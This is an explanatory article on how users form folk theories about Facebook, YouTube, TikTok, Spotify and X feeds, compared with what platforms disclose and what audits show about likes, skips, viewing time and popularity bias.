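Users who knew about Facebook's filter were also more active. They opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 times for the rest, though a few very heavy users pulled the average up. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and Facebook shows these managers how many people each post reaches. Neither years on Facebook nor number of friends made a noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover its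 algorithm unaided. The data fit the reverse explanation about as well, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look through the settings.

Two to six months later the researchers wrote to everybody, and 30 people replied. Twenty-one said they had begun to influence what they saw, mostly by changing settings or by interacting differently with friends. Some had become choosier about what they liked, while others now liked more posts to keep a friend in view. One person had left Facebook, saying she "felt like I was being lied to". For 24 of the 30, satisfaction with the feed was the same as before or higher. These are people's own reports of what they did, and the researchers did not check whether the feeds had changed. (The paper also puts the share who had changed their behaviour at 83%, which is hard to square with the nine people it counts as having changed nothing.)

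### Ten theories of the News Feed

While exploring FeedVis, participants thought aloud about how Facebook chose what to show in their feeds. A year later, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) grouped their explanations into ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives examples of all ten from the participants' own accounts.

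| Theory | One user's version |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with somebody, the more you see of her |
| Global popularity | The more people like a story or comment on it, the more people get to see it |
| Format | A post of plain words reaches more people than one with a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people in your own group, such as "the rugby people" |
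| Original content | A photo you upload yourself travels further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | If you have hidden things like the daily horoscope, similar posts stop appearing |
| Loud and quiet friends | Someone who posts the same thing over and over can bury everyone else's messages |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook can perceive your politics, which is why you see friends' "very liberal posts" |
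| Fresh blood | You see a lot of someone because he became your friend recently |
| Randomness | Facebook sends out perhaps 20% of a friend's posts and may pick them at random |

Most of these are what DeVito and colleagues later called operational theories. The Eye of Providence is the vaguest. According to Quartz, the people who held it thought Facebook "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable". The man who mentioned liberal posts drew his conclusion from an ordinary experience. He might have seen them because he had liberal friends or had clicked on such posts before.

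The theories are also hard for users to tell apart using only their own feeds. Suppose a user befriends a teammate from her rugby club, comments on his first few photos and then sees his posts every day. He is a new friend, he is similar to her, she has interacted with him, and he may just post a lot, so four of the ten theories explain what she sees. She could tell them apart only by changing one thing at a time, such as no longer commenting on his photos.

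People acted on such theories even when they were wrong. Eslami and colleagues recount earlier research in which Facebook users tended to block new mothers because they assumed these women posted too many baby pictures. But the pictures kept appearing because other people liked them, which fits the popularity theory better than the theory of loud friends. In another study, some teenagers believed that Facebook ranked posts with commercial keywords higher, so they added product names to their own posts to get more attention.

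Some people combined theories. The 2016 paper gets its title from a user who would "like" a post and then usually hide it, to show approval without constantly hearing about the subject. That tactic makes sense to someone who believes both that liking a post brings more posts like it and that hiding it brings fewer.

In the last part of the session, the researchers gave participants tasks, such as getting a cousin's story to appear in the feed. Participants used only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to change their feeds, and one said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" Participants probably relied on those two theories because they give users something to do. One person's like hardly matters if popularity decides the feed, and nothing a user does matters if chance decides it. Someone who believed the fresh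 blood theory could in principle unfriend her cousin and add her again, but nobody proposed this.

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* also reports that people who were shown visible hints about how the algorithm worked quickly developed theories about it. The ten theories are therefore partly a product of the experiment. Most participants arrived believing there was nothing to explain, and within an hour they were theorising about two columns that ordinary Facebook users never saw.

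### Survey answers and metaphors

Also in 2015, Rader and Gray asked Facebook users in a single survey question whether they thought their News Feed showed them every post their friends created. Respondents explained their answers in their own words. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) summarises the six kinds of belief that Rader and Gray found. Some people assumed that no selection took place. Others thought that friends restricted who could see a post. Some complained that the feed left out things they would have wanted unless they stepped in, and others blamed it for particular posts they had missed. Another group had noticed patterns that went against what they expected, and the last group speculated about an algorithm.

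In the same survey, 73% felt that some stories were hidden from them, according to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a consultancy's account of the research. This is more compatible than it seems with the laboratory study, where 62.5% expected to see everything. Rader and Gray's question raises the possibility that posts are missing, whereas the story about Sarah does not. Respondents could also say that posts were missing without knowing that software was responsible, for instance because they thought a friend had restricted them. Only 20% speculated about an algorithm, compared with the 37.5% in Illinois who knew of the filter. IntoTheMinds goes too far in saying that the other 80% gave no explanation, since blaming friends' privacy settings is an explanation, though often a mistaken one.

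The belief that feeds show every post was slow to disappear. MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) describes research in which students still made comments such as "I think Facebook just posts the most recent stories at the top". Another student thought that if friends' posts did not appear, "I'm probably just missing" them.

By then researchers had started to study folk theories with much larger groups. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, began by testing a new method of eliciting people's metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter with 3,375 participants. In a study of 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors into folk theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers that tend to go together. They then repeated the analysis with a sample of 1,597.

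Suppose people rate how well the words "spy", "stalker", "butler" and "librarian" describe their feed. If those who rate "spy" highly usually rate "stalker" highly too, but their ratings of "butler" follow no such pattern, the analysis groups "spy" and "stalker" as signs of one underlying belief. "Butler" and "librarian" might be signs of another. The researcher names each belief, but the grouping is based on the respondents' answers, not the researcher's interpretation of them.

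This avoids a weakness of the interview studies, in which researchers decide which remarks belong together. Repeating the analysis on new people also guards against groupings that exist only in one sample. But a metaphor gives less detail than an interview. Someone who calls her feed a spy reveals her attitude to it, and perhaps a belief that it collects data, but not whether she thinks a like counts for more than a comment. Similarly, the Costa Rican listeners' "little buddy" doesn't show how they think Spotify weighs a skipped song. The ten Facebook theories and the metaphors therefore answer somewhat different questions.

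### What YouTube viewers named

YouTube's recommendations are easier to notice than Facebook's filter because YouTube labels them. In early 2019, Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60, six each from Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. The researchers wanted people who had not grown up with recommenders. All the viewers had been to university, and none had training in computing or made videos.

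Each viewer looked at YouTube on a computer or tablet and drew a map of everything she thought influenced her recommendations. Once she had run out of ideas, the interviewer suggested five influences taken from public descriptions of the system: subscriptions, location, likes, sharing and comments. This order helps separate the influences people think of themselves from those they agree to when prompted. The researchers sorted the results into four groups.

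| Who or what decides | Influences that viewers named or accepted |
|---|---|
| The viewer | Videos watched, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, comments, shares |
| Other users | How often they watch a video, their likes and dislikes, their comments |
| The recommender | Similar viewers, similar videos, the time of viewing, the place of viewing |
| The company | Paid places, data from other companies, psychologists on the staff |

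Without prompting, viewers said their watch history and searches affected what they were shown. Several gave the same example of someone who looks up how to tune a guitar and then starts getting videos of singers who play one. Viewers also suggested that recommendations depend on similar viewers and similar videos, which are roughly the ideas behind collaborative and content-based filtering, though no one could explain how a computer would measure the similarity.

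Nobody mentioned subscriptions, likes or comments until the interviewer did, and then most people who discussed them agreed that they must count. People may readily accept an influence they would not have thought of themselves. This is a reason for caution about the high rating that Ridley's Spotify listeners gave to likes, which were on the list they were shown.

Viewers who agreed on an influence often disagreed about how it worked, a difference that a questionnaire listing only influences would not show. One thought that subscribing to a channel brings more videos on the same topic, while another expected more videos from that channel only. A third thought that the channel's total number of subscribers mattered, so a subscription would add to the channel's popularity rather than signal the viewer's own preference.

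No viewer mentioned how long a person watches a video, although YouTube has said that it takes this into account. The interviewers didn't bring up viewing time either, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected the idea or just hadn't thought of it. Nothing on the screen shows viewers that their viewing time counts, and Alvarado and colleagues point out that most of the viewer actions people named correspond to a part of the screen they can operate, such as the search bar or the like button.

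Some participants disliked that other people's viewing affected their recommendations. One hated videos of animal mistreatment but reasoned that YouTube would probably recommend them because many others watch them. A few suspected that YouTube sold places among its recommendations. One was sad to think of "a whole team of psychologists" working to keep people on the platform for profit. Alvarado and colleagues regard the company's role as the new element in their results because earlier studies had not treated it as a separate influence, although DeVito and colleagues had already found Twitter users who believed the company influenced their feeds.

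Sixteen of the 18 viewers knew that YouTube recommended videos, compared with 37.5% of the Illinois participants who knew of Facebook's filter. The researchers suggest that news coverage and YouTube's clear labels may explain the difference. But the tasks were very different, because the YouTube viewers had to point to recommendations on a screen, while the Facebook users had to realise that posts they had never seen were missing.

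Viewers and creators also picture YouTube's algorithm differently. In a study that Alvarado and colleagues review, creators described it as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they have to bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps the audience addicted. Most viewers just called it "the algorithm" or "the system". Creators may think of it as someone to please because they depend on it for an audience and perhaps an income.

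### From friends to viewing habits

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, depends more on the recommender than Facebook's or YouTube's does, because whom the user follows does not decide what appears there. Most research on what TikTok users believe about the feed consists of small interview studies, and *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reviews several. One used 24 interviews to study how TikTok's recommendations interact with a person's sense of self. In another, 15 American users described their folk theories of the recommender. A third dealt with videos that people did not want.

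*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports earlier research in which TikTok users often assumed that a video's engagement, posting time and number of hashtags were the key factors. Posting time and hashtags mainly interest people who want an audience for a video, since viewers have no control over them. TikTok users thus have theories about how to be seen and theories about what they are shown, and the two are easy to confuse. Facebook users already had both kinds, and their format and original-content theories were about reaching other people.

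In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) studied TikTok users' theories about how the platform treats people of different identities. Users also report that the "Not interested" button does not stop unwanted videos (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026).

Comparing these studies with the Facebook ones shows that friends dropped out of people's theories as feeds came to depend more on watching. At least four of the ten Facebook theories concern the person who posted: whether they are new, loud, similar to the user or someone the user often interacts with. In the YouTube study, the other people are strangers who matter as a crowd or because their tastes match the user's. The rule behind the personal engagement theory survived, but it applied to videos instead of friends. Facebook users expected to see more of a friend if they commented on her posts,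 while YouTube viewers expected to see more guitar videos if they searched for them.

Users also came to interpret surprises in their feeds differently. In 2015, a friend's missing posts could make a user doubt the friendship. On an app full of strangers' videos, people instead wonder why the app chose a particular video for them. However, no researcher followed the same people from one kind of feed to the other, and the studies differ in country, year and questions as well as platform.

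Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), a study of feeds and well-being, described how upsetting it can be to wonder what decides their feeds. One often saw a "heavy video" about mental health on first opening an app, which affected their "whole mood" for the day. Participants worried that someone nearby might see such videos and learn something private. They also believed that the apps might use their interactions with mental-health content in ways they did not anticipate, and some thought that feeds exploited their behavior. The researchers call the underlying problem entanglement, meaning that users cannot clearly connect their actions with the system's responses.

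Entanglement is a more serious difficulty than the one the Facebook users had, because people may see no obvious link between what they did and what they are shown. A Facebook user who commented on her cousin's photo and then saw more of her cousin's posts could form a rule, even if it was wrong. It is harder to form one after opening an app to a video about depression. The viewer may have searched for something, or stopped on a similar video last week while answering the door.

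Other people are confident that they control their own feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) discussed the difference between the news people say they want and the news they click on. One of the participants most satisfied with their feeds said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content." Dissatisfied participants thought that algorithms followed an agenda unrelated to their preferences. Ridley's listeners disagreed in nearly the same way, with some thinking that Spotify complied with them and others that it decided for them. People's beliefs about who is in control may well result from how satisfied they are, since it is pleasant to take credit for a good feed and natural to blame the company for a bad one.

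The same participants compared a feed curated for an imagined user with one designed to maximise engagement. One participant had tried to balance the curated feed so that it showed both sides. In the engagement feed, the participants noticed that short and visual posts came first, and they reasoned that the algorithm promoted provocative material even when it went against users' true preferences. Their theory was about right here, because the researchers had chosen engagement as that feed's goal. The participants also had the advantage of seeing two feeds side by side, much as the Facebook users did with FeedVis.

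### Who gets the blame on Xiaohongshu

People's theories about their feeds can include who they think is responsible for a change. In June 2026 Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app also known as RedNote, launched a World Cup channel, which many users took as an attempt to attract men to the app. For *Making Sense of Audience Change*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) collected 808 different comments from eight busy threads and analysed the 262 that dealt with the change.

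Some commenters thought of personalisation as a wall that kept social circles and interests apart, and felt that it had failed when unwanted posts got through. Others explained the change by the company's wish for new users and revenue, or by the newcomers' behaviour. Commenters also disagreed about whether gender should decide who belonged on the platform. Ten years earlier, Facebook users who did not know about the algorithm had blamed their friends or themselves for posts missing from their feeds. The Xiaohongshu commenters knew about the algorithm, so they could blame it, the company or other users.

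Seventy comments contained both an explanation and a proposed response. People who blamed the algorithm mostly favoured technical remedies, while those who blamed other users more often wanted to enforce norms or teach newcomers how to behave. The association was strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.583 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Zhou and Zhou ran a permutation test, shuffling the pairings many times, and chance alone produced so strong a link in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles.

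The threads are not a fair sample of Xiaohongshu users, because the researchers searched for terms such as "increase in male users" and chose posts with many comments and likes. People are also likely to propose a remedy that suits the cause they have just named in the same comment, whatever they later do. Still, the pattern fits the link between theories and complaints that DeVito and colleagues found on Twitter. There was no significant link, though, between whom commenters blamed and whether they approved of the change (V = 0.200).

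## Do likes, skips and viewing time count the way people think?

Most people in these studies think that a recommender responds to what they do, and many assume that it responds most to their deliberate actions. Ridley's Spotify listeners rated their own actions above every other factor on the list. The YouTube viewers whom Alvarado and colleagues interviewed agreed that likes and subscriptions must count, but none of them mentioned how long they watched. Spotify, TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X have all published accounts of their recommenders. These accounts all confirm that the user's own behaviour matters a great deal, but they give less support to the idea that deliberate actions matter most.

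### Spotify's taste profile

Spotify explains its recommendations on a public page, which it last updated on 12 March 2026. The page describes four groups of inputs.

| Input | What it includes | One of Spotify's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Taste profile | Searching, listening, skipping, saving to Your Library | Someone who listens to an artist may get more songs by that artist |
| Information about the listener | General location, device, language, age, whom she follows | Someone who sets the app to German may get German-speaking podcasts |
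| Trends | What users in general like and do | If many people choose one search result, others who search for similar things will probably see it |
| The content itself | Genre, release date, podcast category | Someone who plays a lot of pop may get similar pop songs |

Spotify's "taste profile" is its running interpretation of a listener's taste. The company calls it "the most important input", but adds that each input's importance can change over time and with how a person uses the app. It also says commercial considerations may influence recommendations in some cases. Spotify doesn't give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether a skip counts for more than a save.

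Ridley's listeners were therefore right to put their own listening first. Likes are harder to judge, because the closest thing to a like on Spotify's list is saving a song, which appears alongside searching and skipping with no indication of which matters more.

People also play songs they don't especially like, such as a toddler's favourites. Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist or track from their taste profile, although excluding a playlist only gives it "less influence" on later recommendations.

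Tapping "not interested" or the thumbs-down brings fewer similar recommendations. Hiding a track keeps it out of one playlist, and Premium subscribers can then also "snooze" it everywhere for 30 days. Spotify does not say that hiding a track affects similar songs, so a listener who hides a ballad to get fewer ballads may not get that result.

Spotify has also announced a test version of a taste profile that listeners can read and correct, starting with Premium subscribers in New Zealand. They can say that the profile is inaccurate or ask for more or less of something, and their feedback affects what appears on the app's homepage. Some of Ridley's participants had wanted something like this.

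### What a skip tells a music service

In the same newsroom, Molly Holder, Spotify's senior director of personalization, said that adding a song to a playlist, hearing it to the end or skipping it "sends us clear signals". A skip is easy to record, but its meaning is less clear. Someone may skip a song because she hates it, has heard it four times this week, or finds it too slow for running.

Services use skips anyway, because they need examples of what people don't want. In training, the software scores a song the listener liked and one she didn't, and adjusts itself if the disliked song scores higher. Many systems have no record of dislikes, so they pick the second song at random from the catalogue. That song often belongs to an unrelated genre, so the software gets very good at telling a punk fan's favourites from polkas but learns little about which of two punk songs she would prefer.

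Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, tried replacing the random songs with songs the same listener had rejected. They work at SiriusXM, which owns the internet radio service Pandora. They used about ten million Pandora listening histories and eight million listening sessions from data Spotify had released for research. The Pandora data had 13 skips for every four thumbs-up and one thumbs-down.

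The researchers tested the trained software on feedback from the following month. It had to score a song the listener had given a thumbs-up above one from the same station that she had given a thumbs-down. In the Spotify data, the pair was a song played and a song skipped. Guessing would be right half the time. Training on real rejections raised accuracy by about six percentage points over training only on positive feedback and random songs.

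Nearly all of this gain came from using rejected songs as contrasts in training. Adding rejections to each listener's history, to help predict what she would like next, improved accuracy by only about half a point. This gives some reason to doubt that each skip has much effect on a listener's own recommendations. But about a third of the Pandora users had skipped songs without ever giving a thumbs-up, and for them skips were the main evidence available.

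Mei and colleagues also ranked the rejections they could contrast with a liked song. They preferred a thumbs-down from the same day and station, then a skip from the same day and station, then a thumbs-down from a later day. They ranked the skip above the later thumbs-down, even though a thumbs-down is more deliberate. Their reason was that musical taste depends on the occasion. A person may like jazz and rock but not in the same session, and may approve of a song on one station and reject it on another.

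This was a test on past data, and radio listeners don't choose the songs they hear, so a skip may mean something different when someone is playing her own playlist. The test doesn't show how Spotify weighs skips now, but it does show that a music service can get useful information from them. Any single skip is ambiguous, but the misleading ones partly cancel out over millions of listeners.

### Watching to the end on TikTok and YouTube

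Watching is even more important as evidence on a video app, where people do it all the time and tap buttons only now and then. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* points out that most social networks begin with users choosing whom to friend or follow, whereas TikTok starts making inferences from behaviour such as how long someone watches a video. (A new user can also choose some broad interests, such as dogs.)

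When TikTok first explained its recommender in June 2020, its examples of strong signals were watching a video to the end, sharing it, and following its creator, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about “the algorithm”* (2020). The first is implicit and the other two are deliberate. TikTok (2023) still describes a feed that responds to each user's interests. Moraru's (2023) guide for marketers, updated in November 2026, lists the three groups of signals that TikTok names: user interactions, information about the video, and device and account settings. Strong signs of interest, such as finishing a longer video, carry the most weight, but TikTok publishes no formula.

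TikTok's description of its system puts watching a whole video in the same class as a share or a follow, though it doesn't rank watching above deliberate acts in general. A user who never taps anything can therefore still send strong signals, which would probably surprise people who think that only the buttons count.

YouTube says on its help page that searches, subscriptions and likes help it predict what a person will want to watch. It uses dislikes and "Not interested" to decide what to avoid, and treats "Don't recommend channel" as a sign that the person did not enjoy the channel. This confirms most of the influences that viewers in Alvarado and colleagues' study accepted when the interviewer suggested them.

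Viewing time also counts. YouTube explains why with the example of a tennis fan who watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, Social Media Today reports. She clicks on both videos, so clicks alone would suggest she likes them equally, but her viewing time shows that she prefers the highlights.

Viewing time is a crude measure, since people can watch something to the end and regret it. Search Engine Journal quotes Todd Beaupré, who works on YouTube's recommendations, saying that the company also wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". YouTube estimates this from likes, dislikes and surveys that ask viewers to rate videos, so this feedback partly serves to correct what viewing time suggests.

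YouTube also uses the same behaviour in a second way that viewers easily miss. It separates signals about a viewer's preferences from signals about how a video performs when offered to people. A YouTube summary lists the performance signals as how often viewers choose the video, how long they watch on average, and how they rate it. Your twenty minutes of tennis therefore count as evidence of your preferences and of the video's performance, which can affect other people's recommendations.

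### What Meta predicts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes "system cards" that list some of the main predictions behind each feed. Four of them cover the feeds that most people see. *Instagram Feed AI system* and *Facebook Feed AI system*, both from June 2026, cover posts from accounts a user follows or is connected to. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, also from June 2026, covers suggested posts, and *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, from November 2025, covers short videos.

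| Feed | Deliberate acts that Meta predicts | Other behaviour that Meta predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, followed accounts | Sending the post to someone by direct message | Skipping the post; time spent on it; turning the sound on |
| Instagram Reels | Commenting, resharing, following the creator, tapping "Interested" | Watching for under three seconds; watching for longer than 95% of viewers of equally long reels |
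| Facebook, connected accounts | Tapping "Show more"; clicking a link to another site | Scrolling past; skipping a video; how long the user will stay on the linked site |
| Facebook, suggested posts | Liking, sharing, joining a group, tapping "X" on the post | Time spent looking at the post; taking a screenshot |

After a quick first selection, the software scores about 100 reels, or about 500 posts in the two feeds of connected accounts, using predictions like these. The cards do not give the weights, and Meta warns that its predictions and signals change often.

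One of the Reels predictions compares a user's viewing time with that of other people who watched reels of the same length, so half a minute on a short video counts for more than half a minute on a long one.

The cards support the Facebook theory of personal engagement, that you see more of the people you interact with. Meta predicts whether a user wants to engage with a friend's posts partly from how often she has liked or commented on them and how much she has searched for that friend. But it also counts how many times she has scrolled quickly past the friend's posts in the past seven days. A user who comments on her cousin's photos once a month and scrolls quickly past the rest gives Meta both kinds of evidence, though she probably remembers only the comments.

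Most of this evidence also counts for only a limited time. To predict whether someone will like a suggested post, Meta looks at how many posts on the same topic they have liked in the last 30 days and how many of the author's posts they have liked in the last three months. Tapping "Show more" or "Show less" changes the score of similar posts only temporarily, so people who expect to set their preferences once will find that their feed drifts back to reflecting their usual behaviour.

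The Facebook user who would "like" a post and then hide it was right to assume that the two acts work against each other. Meta says that hiding a post helps to limit similar content, and it treats likes as a sign of interest. Without knowing how much weight Meta gives each, nobody outside the company can say which has the stronger effect.

### What a like is worth on X

X is the only major social network to publish parts of its ranking code. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to release the code and update it every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). Researchers were unimpressed by the first release because it did not help outsiders understand how X works, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). A larger release in August included the weights, Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*.

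X's code uses a weighted sum like Thorburn and colleagues' simplified formula, but with several dozen predicted actions. Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, lists the latest weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Replying to an original post by someone who follows the user back | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
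| Sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Liking | 0.708 |
| Opening the post and staying at least ten seconds | 0.385 |
| Clicking | 0.274 |
| Bookmarking | 0 |
| Finishing a video of more than 30 seconds | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking as "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

On X, a like has one of the smallest weights of any positive action, partly because people like posts far more often than they do things like copy links. The predicted probability of a like is therefore usually much higher. Rare actions need large weights to affect a post's total score, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that X's weights make up for the difference in probability.

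With invented probabilities, the arithmetic for two posts might look like this:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of copying the link | Chance of "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.071 + 0 − 0.056 = 0.015 |
| Post B | 3% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.021 + 0.040 − 0.011 = 0.050 |

The user is more than three times as likely to like Post A as Post B, but Post B ranks higher because a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will reject Post A cancels most of the value it gets from the likelihood that she will like it.

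The published weights apply to predictions about one user, not to the likes and reports a post has received, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. Misreading them has produced a new folk theory that a single report cancels 468 likes, which people calculated by dividing the August weight of a report (−234) by that of a like (0.5). Mick's statement that one likely "Not interested" now weighs as much as 78.7 likes also refers to predictions about one user.

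The model uses a user's past likes to help predict her behaviour, and one of the things it predicts is whether she will like a post. The weight of 0.708 applies only to that prediction. It doesn't measure how much liking a post today will change her feed tomorrow, because the model learned from data how to use people's histories, and no single number in the code records that effect. The table therefore doesn't show that likes are worthless or give users a reason to stop liking posts.

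Following an account also affects the feed in ways the table doesn't show. X gathers recent posts from the accounts a user follows as a separate set of candidates, and the August code lowered the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

Viewing time seems to count for less on X than on TikTok. X's August code gave a small positive weight to each second a user was likely to spend on a post, and no weight to whether the user was likely to stop at it. This may soon change. In October 2026 Musk described work on predicting how long people look at posts and which ones they read to the end, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X has not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions will matter.

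X often changes the weights. By Mick's record, the weight for "Not interested" has changed four times, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 now. Mick reads this as a growing penalty, but the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. Relative to a like, the penalty shrank, from about 86 likes to about 79. Mick also found that the public code is missing at least one switch that affects the ranking, so it may not match the running version exactly.

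In the August code, X can also keep a user's scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when she refreshes. If she taps "Not interested" and refreshes immediately to check whether it worked, she may see much the same feed and decide that the button does nothing.

### Tests from outside

Documents and code show which actions a system uses, but not how much each one changes a real feed. Researchers have tried to measure this by running audits with accounts they control.

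Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, compared automated accounts that differed in one respect, such as whether they followed creators, liked videos or watched some videos for longer than others. All three changed what TikTok showed, with following having the strongest influence, then liking, then viewing time. So users who believed their deliberate actions shaped their feeds were at least partly right at the time. The accounts were automated, though, and TikTok may have changed its recommender many times since.

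This result seems to conflict with the usual description of TikTok. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), for example, reports that the app relies heavily on implicit signals such as viewing time. Both can be true, because a single follow may affect the feed more than a single finished video, but people finish videos far more often than they follow creators. Suppose one follow has ten times the effect of one finished video, and a user finishes 100 videos for every creator she follows. Her watching then shapes her feed ten times as much as her following does, but she remembers the follow because she decided to do it.

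*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) compared ways of rejecting videos on YouTube. Automated accounts first watched many videos on one topic, which filled more of their homepages with it. Each account then tried to get rid of the topic by one method, which was either disliking videos it had watched, deleting them from its history, or tapping "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on new recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. Deliberate feedback can therefore have a large effect, but the dislike button is a weaker way to give it. The result does not carry over to TikTok, where users complain that the button of the same name does little.

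An earlier release of Twitter's code also gave negative feedback a high weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly concluded from it that people can improve their feeds by spending some time showing the system what they don't want.

Even when a deliberate act counts heavily, the system may draw the wrong inference from it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in each person's "Following" feed with those X's recommender selected for "For You". The recommender was more likely to amplify posts that went against a user's values than posts that fitted them.

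The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and X treats the engagement as interest. Someone who writes an angry reply does so deliberately, but in order to object. Another possible explanation is that people choose whom to follow partly based on shared values, so posts from strangers would match their values less well even if a recommender ignored replies.

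## Do popularity and paid promotion decide what is shown?

A listener who plays only string quartets may still be recommended a chart hit, and she is likely to put it down to popularity or money. Both beliefs came up in the interviews. Some Facebook users thought that the stories with the most likes reached the most people, and some Spotify listeners suspected that artists who kept reappearing had paid for it. Popularity does affect what is shown, mostly because of how recommenders learn. Money does too, but in fewer places than suspicious listeners think, and Spotify has not published how large that effect is.

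### How popularity gets in

Popularity affects what Spotify recommends partly by design, since Spotify names trends among its inputs. Often the popularity that matters is within a group. If a podcast does well with fans of a listener's favourite musician, Spotify may recommend it to her even if it isn't popular with anyone else.

Services also use popularity when they have no record of what someone likes. By the simple measure of similarity described earlier, a listener who joined this morning has no songs in common with anyone, so collaborative filtering gives every song a score of zero. The service can start with her age, language and location, and some apps ask new users to pick a few interests. Beyond that, the sensible guess is whatever most people like. If one listener in 20 enjoys a certain hit and one in 1,000 enjoys a song picked at random, she is 50 times as likely to enjoy the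 hit. Popularity becomes a less useful guide as she plays more songs, so a complaint that the app only pushes hits may be true in her first week but false a few months later.

Nobody has finished listening to a new song, so collaborative filtering can't suggest it to anyone, and a rule that favours popular songs works against it. The service can instead compare its sound with other songs or use data about the artist, and human editors can feature it. Using data from 2017 to 2020, Aguiar (2025) found that a place on one of Spotify's new-music playlists caused a large rise in a song's streams.

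The remaining effect is a by-product that nobody has to intend. Recall Mira, whose listening resembles Jonas's (0.75) much more than Priya's (0.20). Jonas has finished song 4, and Priya has finished song 5. Now suppose that song 5 is a hit, and that four more listeners, each as unlike Mira as Priya is, have finished it too. A simple system adds up the similarities of everyone who finished a song:

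- Song 4: 0.75 (Jonas alone)
- Song 5: 5 × 0.20 = 1.00

So Mira gets the hit, although the one person who shares her taste preferred a different song. The software could divide each total by the number of listeners, which would put song 4 back on top. But then a song that one very similar person had finished would beat a song that 50 fairly similar people had finished, and the second is probably the safer recommendation. Engineers have to compromise between totals and averages.

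### How strong the bias is

Researchers call this tendency popularity bias, which *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines as recommenders disproportionately showing items that are already well known. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) tested two algorithms on data from the music site Last.fm. The more popular an artist was, the more often both algorithms recommended them. Users with little interest in popular items got the recommendations that matched the mix of their past choices least closely.

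A second measure compares the popularity of the recommended items with that of the items the user normally chooses. By this measure, users with niche tastes again fared worst for films and anime, but for music, other groups fared worse. The researchers attribute this difference to the measure, which counts an artist once no matter how often someone plays them, even though people replay music far more than they rewatch films.

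*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test of a recommendation model from the streaming service Deezer on playlist data that Spotify had released. The researchers measured how unequally the model spread its recommendations using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. The result was 0.87. Songs that were common in the training data made up an even larger share of the recommendations, and the model never recommended many rarer songs.

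Recommenders aren't the only reason for the inequality. According to figures cited in the same work, 90% of streams go to 1% of artists, and the top 1% of new songs get 99.99% of radio plays. Radio, which doesn't use collaborative filtering, is therefore at least as lopsided.

Popularity bias may also reinforce itself. *Stay or Stray* (2026) used about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service to run a 100,000-step simulation, in which popularity bias emerged as the paper's theory had predicted. In the service's records, people who stopped using it had tended to click on songs lower down the list, which suggests they preferred less popular music. If listeners with niche tastes leave, the software has less evidence about niche songs and recommends them even less.

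These were tests on stored data and simulations. They show that the bias arises easily, but they don't measure how much of it remains in Spotify's or YouTube's recommendations today. The companies have reasons to correct it. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* lists harms to platforms, including dissatisfied users and niche creators who leave. *Stay or Stray* tested one correction that reduced the bias.

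### Why a high like count is not enough

People often have a simpler belief about social feeds, that a post with a huge number of likes gets shown to everyone. As the scoring examples showed, a post's score depends on how likely the particular user is to respond, and total likes are a poor guide to that. Suppose 10 million people have seen Post A and 200,000 liked it, while 1,000 people have seen Post B and 150 liked it. Post A has over 1,300 times as many likes, but only 2% of its viewers liked it, compared with 15% for Post B. YouTube's performance signals also depend on how viewers respond, so a large audience alone isn't enough for a video to do well on them.

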